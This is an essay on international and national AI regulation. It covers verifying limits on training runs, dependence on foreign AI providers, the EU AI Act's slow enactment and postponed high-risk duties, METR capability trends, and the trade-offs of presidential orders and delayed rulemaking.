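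Large AI training runs are hard to hide. With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days and draw 14 megawatts. With 100,000 chips, it would take only 29 days but draw 140 megawatts, about as much power as a small city uses. A state that wanted to cheat could therefore shorten the run only by using a facility that is easier to detect.

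A treaty that limited training would be easier to verify than one that required armies to stop using models they already had, because a finished model can run on a single server. But dependence is greatest on the models already in use.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Using several together would help if one failed, but they say much of the technology still needs to be built or tested against determined attackers. States also fear that inspectors would steal their models or learn military secrets. Equipment inside the data centre could do the analysis and release only a yes-or-no answer, but both sides would have to trust it.

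### Chemical and biological weapons

Treaties ban both chemical and biological weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty has routine inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague visit these sites. The inspectors also watched the destruction of the declared weapons, which ended in 2023. The United States finished 11 years after its final treaty deadline. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, but inspections gave other governments evidence to act on.

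The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

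Big data centres are more like chemical plants, which inspectors can find and visit, while small servers running copied models are more like biological laboratories. Civilian use does not rule out inspection, since chemical inspectors regularly visit ordinary factories.

But the comparison fails in two ways. A state could destroy its nerve gas without closing a hospital, whereas the same AI model may help an army choose targets and a hospital write letters. The model would stay, so limiting its military use would mean policing instructions and access. Inspectors can also watch a furnace destroy a tonne of nerve gas and know that it is gone, but if they watch an official delete a model, they cannot know whether another copy exists.

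### States that rent their AI

Most countries would join an AI treaty as customers of foreign developers. They could promise to limit how their own hospitals and armies use a model, but only the country where the developer works could easily control how the model is trained. That country could also cut off their access. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) traces Europe's recent worries to the June export order, which also prompted Britain to estimate the cost of losing access. European leaders put AI sovereignty on the agenda of a summit in Dublin on 13 November.

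A renting state's regulator has less leverage over the developer too. Suppose a country provides 2 percent of a developer's revenue, but its hospitals get all of their AI from that developer. If the country banned the developer, the developer would lose 2 percent of its revenue and the hospitals would lose all of their AI. Ten such countries buying together would provide 20 percent of the revenue and could insist on longer notice, inspection rights or a copy of the system installed on their own computers. Joint purchasing would give them less protection against an order from the developer's government, which may care more about security than about the developer's sales.

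Local data centres help a country keep an installed model running if a foreign company closes its accounts, but the country still depends on the state that controls the chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne adds that the rules cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he does stop them, countries that want local data centres will have to find non-American companies to build them.

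Open models are the best protection against a sudden loss of access, although several of the strongest come from China, whose government could stop future releases. A country could keep a tested open model for its most important services and rent a better one for everything else. In a crisis, it would lose some quality but keep its hospitals working.

A supplier state could also promise by treaty not to cut off its customers, but trade agreements usually let governments break such promises for national security, and a government that ordered a cut-off would probably give that reason. Customers would be safer if they also controlled something the supplier needed. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, in response to American tariffs in 2025, and Wu reports that Washington was still trying to get shipments back to normal in September 2026. Europe could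 similarly threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. Doing so would hurt ASML and, eventually, the European customers who need the chips, so the threat would be credible only if Europe could bear the loss for longer than the United States.

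## Can lawmaking keep up with technical change?

Treaties are slow to take effect, and most national laws are not much faster. Two years after it opened for signature, the Framework Convention on AI still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and armies kept building AI into their work. By the time a law takes effect, institutions may depend too heavily on an AI system to give it up easily.

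David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has spread so far that changing it is slow and expensive. In the withdrawal model, officials learn more about *H*, the expected harm, while *c* × *T*, the disruption cost, grows. Italy could suspend ChatGPT with little disruption in 2023 partly because the product had been released only four months earlier.

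Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they could correct later, so that learning about a harm late would matter less.

### Why law falls behind

The dilemma would exist even if parliaments could pass laws overnight. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on a related difficulty called the pacing problem, in which law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Marchant argues there that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down in recent decades while technology has sped up. The problem has several causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

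Slow procedure is the most familiar reason lawmaking falls behind technical change. An EU law normally needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states' ministers. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule and consider the public's comments before adopting a final one. These steps take time, but they also let people point out mistakes.

Passing laws faster would not help when nobody has the facts needed to write them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, putting AI into government work involves many choices that could affect safety or constitutional values, and Congress cannot easily foresee them all, let alone write a rule for each.

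A law's categories can also become outdated. Marchant gives the example of an American clean-air law that tied its deadlines to a particular ozone standard. It also required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard, but Congress made no provision for the deadlines to change with it. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare American technology law to old software full of hasty patches. In 1988, for instance, Congress protected the privacy of video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history, but the law covered little else. Courts sometimes extend an old category to cover a new case, as the D.C. Circuit did when it treated Claude's training as manipulation under a 2018 supply-chain law.

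Some delay is deliberate. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the adviser David Sacks persuaded President Trump in a last-minute call in May 2026 to scrap an order for a longer government review of AI models. Trump later signed a weaker version. The same sources say Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled a plan for a regulator funded by the industry. They may believe such rules would do harm, but a developer also gains from delay because its customers become more dependent in the meantime, which makes any later rule harder to enforce.

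### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

All these causes appear in the history of the EU's AI Act.

| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 588 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1,198 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 1,564 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 1,929 |
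| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | 2,416 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | 2,660 |

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI by their risk. Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The slow procedure gave them time to correct an outdated category. If the EU had finished the law in 2022, it would probably have lacked the chapter that now matters most for general AI systems.

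The high-risk duties are late for another reason. The Act sets out what high-risk systems must achieve but leaves the details to technical standards, which were not ready. The duties cover AI used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, among other fields, according to the National Law Review. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

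Lawmakers then fast-tracked the change. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the member states approved it on 29 June 2026. According to TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed. The EU took 250 days to postpone the rules, compared with more than three years to write them. Changing a date takes much less drafting than writing a new law, but the episode suggests that procedure delays the EU less when governments and companies want the same thing.

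*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, which found that 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. A count of meetings cannot establish that lobbying caused the delay, and the missing standards were a real obstacle.

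### How much AI changed in the meantime

METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, measures how fast AI abilities grow using a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The researchers estimate how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to try it, and then give the same tasks to an AI agent. They fit a curve to the agent's results, which shows its chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

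An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes them several times faster than a person, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work alone.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon of the best models has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. The AI Act took 1,929 days to get from proposal to enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, so the number of doublings in that time was about

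1,929 / 196.5 ≈ 9.8

That would be a 900-fold increase in the length of task a model can handle. The figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's earlier, almost identical estimate of the doubling time had a range of 162 to 223 days, which would put the increase between about 400-fold and 3,800-fold.

The trend also combines two sets of tests, because METR did not remeasure models from before 2023. The newest model in the data came out in November 2025, so the last eight months of the comparison are extrapolated. Progress may have been faster than the long-run figure suggests, since the doubling time from 2024 on was only 88.6 days. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

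Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and it says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job.

Even a perfect measure of ability would not be enough to determine how outdated a law had become. A duty to report serious incidents applies to weak and strong models alike, whereas a threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. Europe also had other laws in force during the 1,929 days, and Italy's regulator used one of them, a data protection law that had applied since 2018, to suspend ChatGPT. The 9.8 doublings are best read as a warning about rules that depend on what models could do when lawmakers wrote the rules.

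### Capability or adoption?

Lawmakers are far behind advances in AI capability, which they have to keep up with when the danger is a new ability, such as finding unknown software flaws. Adoption has been slower, and that is the pace they have to match if the danger is that institutions become unable to give AI up.

At the rate the Census Bureau measured between November 2025 and October 2026, the share of American businesses using AI would double in about 21 months. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling AI agents grew almost as fast. At this pace, adoption would have doubled about three times in 1,929 days, not 9.8 times. Using AI also falls far short of depending on it, so a law that takes five years might still come before the average firm depends on AI.

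The institutions that matter most can adopt AI much faster than the average institution. American defence agencies first used Claude in 2024 and depended on it heavily by February 2026, at most 26 months later. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to get from proposal to publication. At that pace, a legislature that started work on a law the day those agencies first used Claude would have published it more than a year after they became heavily dependent.

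A rule that applies when an institution adopts AI does not have to keep up with each technical change. For example, Congress could require its approval before an agency puts AI into a major function, and could withhold it until the agency had tested a fallback. Congress would not have to predict every use, but it would have to decide quickly, or agencies might miss out on useful tools or relabel major projects as minor ones to avoid the wait.

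The AI Act partly does the opposite, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless someone significantly modifies them. Soares quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Systems intended for public authorities have until the end of 2030 to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, fears that companies will rush their riskiest products to market to escape the rules.

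The postponement therefore delays protection by 16 months and also exempts more systems. If the number of high-risk systems doubled every 21 months, about 70 percent more would be on the market by the new deadline than by the old one. Many would probably lose their exemption eventually, since developers update AI products often and some updates would count as significant. But a company could avoid improving a product to keep it exempt, and its customers would then depend on an old system that the law didn't cover.

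### Rules that can change without a new law

Marchant's suggestions for speeding up the law include quicker rulemaking, periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. Recent AI laws and proposals contain several such measures, though few have had a real test.

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold itself, through a delegated act. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This could take months, while a new law would take years, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in late 2026. The Commission can change only what the Act allows it to, so it could not have used a delegated act to add the missing chapter on general-purpose models.

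California's frontier AI law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, with the first review due by January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which take effect if the legislature passes them. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary update its definitions directly. That would be quicker, but it would give companies near the threshold for coverage a reason to lobby the secretary every year.

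**Standards.** Technical standards are easier to revise than laws, and engineers can write them in more detail. They have failed so far for high-risk systems, because companies had to wait for the standards to know exactly how to comply. The code of practice for general-purpose models went better. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, it was ready shortly before the duties began in August 2025, and most of the developers it was written for have signed it. A late standard does less damage if the law sets a simple default rule to apply until the standard is ready.

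**Sunset clauses.** Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The override would then expire unless Congress renewed it. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an end date, renewed them repeatedly, and let some lapse only in 2020. An expiry date also favours those who want a law to end. Developers could end a safety duty that had an expiry date just by blocking its renewal.

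A rule can depend on what a model can do instead of how much computing power was used to train it. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability to determine whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary scheme, developers of such models could give the government access up to 30 days before wider release, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

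OpenAI's safety framework provides better evidence that such triggers can work, since early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability helped bring about the August pause. But a legal trigger needs a test that is ready on time. METR says one evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon. A law that relied on that figure could not have been applied to them then. The trigger also stops distinguishing between models once they all pass the hardest test.

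In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI could soon do much of the paperwork that makes regulation expensive. Lawmakers could therefore pass a rule early and have it take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Fortune's *How AI can help regulators get out of entrepreneurs' way* (2025) suggests that regulators could also use AI to test a draft rule, for instance by checking which disclosures would satisfy it and how different audiences would react to them.

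There is little evidence yet about how well this works, but ordinary software gives some indication. In a 2024 trial of the technology registers that EU financial rules require, automated checks found errors in more than 90 percent of the nearly 1,000 registers submitted. Many had only a few errors, and finding them before the real deadline was useful. However, such a program can check whether a bank has named an alternative supplier, but not whether the bank could switch to it. AI might assess an exit plan better than a simple program, but it could not replace a real test.

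### What is lost when presidents make the rules

A president can act faster than any of these procedures allow. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, and the export order in June took effect about as quickly. In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe such orders as a distinct way of governing the economy, in which the president uses constitutional powers, or broad powers delegated by Congress, to impose rules that Congress never specifically considered. They expect the practice to grow because Congress is deadlocked, courts have become stricter with agencies, and judges defer to presidents on foreign affairs.

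Much of the speed comes from skipping steps that protect other people. The law that requires agencies to publish draft rules and take comments does not apply to the president, and courts have less scope to review his decisions. Richard Murphy's Jotwell review of the article quotes its point that the president decides "which outside interest groups to consult". Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the resulting rules are less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

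In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An expert interviewed in Syracuse University's *AI policy expert discusses changing regulatory landscape* (2025) expected the revocation to undo the minimal steps the country had taken to regulate AI. As Ramzanali and Lenhart note, the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI ended after informal negotiations. Other developers could therefore learn little about what the government would accept next time.

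Unstable rules are especially harmful where institutions depend on AI. A hospital that expects the next president to cancel the order has little reason to pay for a fallback. Similarly, some officials saw little reason to hurry when they expected the dispute over Claude to end in a settlement.

Quick action may also produce nothing binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump signed two executive orders and a voluntary accord with six companies. Neither order placed a safety duty on developers. One replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and the other revamped a government website.

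Some emergencies still need a decision within hours, for example when criminals are using a model to break into banks. An emergency order could allow a fast response but expire after, say, 60 days unless the legislature confirmed it. Officials would have to explain their reasons publicly before then, and institutions would know when to expect a lasting decision.

### The case for waiting

Rules written later are sometimes better. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that rules written while a technology's uses are still uncertain lead to "targeting errors". Such rules can forbid useful applications while missing harmful ones. The group adds that the cost of complying with fragmented or overly detailed rules can keep small firms out of the market. If that happened with AI, customers would have fewer suppliers to switch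 to, and rules meant to control the big developers could increase dependence on them.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo agrees that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) is just as critical of the postponement, which she thinks gave Brussels time without fixing the requirements. Waiting helps only if lawmakers use the time to learn and then change the law.

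In his introduction to the 2011 collection, Andrew Askland considers a compromise in which the law mostly leaves a technology alone until it is nearly ready for use. He objects that regulators who have followed the technology from the start will understand it better, and that early contact can influence its design before other systems rely on it. His objection supports giving AI regulators access and technical staff early, even if they write few detailed rules.

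Whether lawmakers should wait to pass a rule depends on how much harder it will be to enforce later. Suppose a detailed rule passed now has a 40 percent chance of being badly aimed and wasting $5 billion before lawmakers can repair it, an expected loss of $2 billion. Waiting three years would avoid that loss. But suppose the government then has to withdraw the system, and growing dependence has raised the cost of disruption from $1 billion to $4 billion. Waiting has saved $2 billion and cost $3 billion, not counting any harm the system did in the meantime. If customers had kept tested fallbacks that limited the disruption cost to $1.5 billion, waiting would have been the better choice as long as the fallbacks cost less than $1.5 billion.

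Lawmakers can therefore wait longer to write detailed rules about models if they act early on fallbacks and exit plans. A duty to test a fallback each year does not depend on how a model works or how capable it is, so it should go out of date slowly. But the duty should apply only to work that people cannot safely go without. A small clinic that uses AI only to draft letters, for example, would gain nothing from an annual test.
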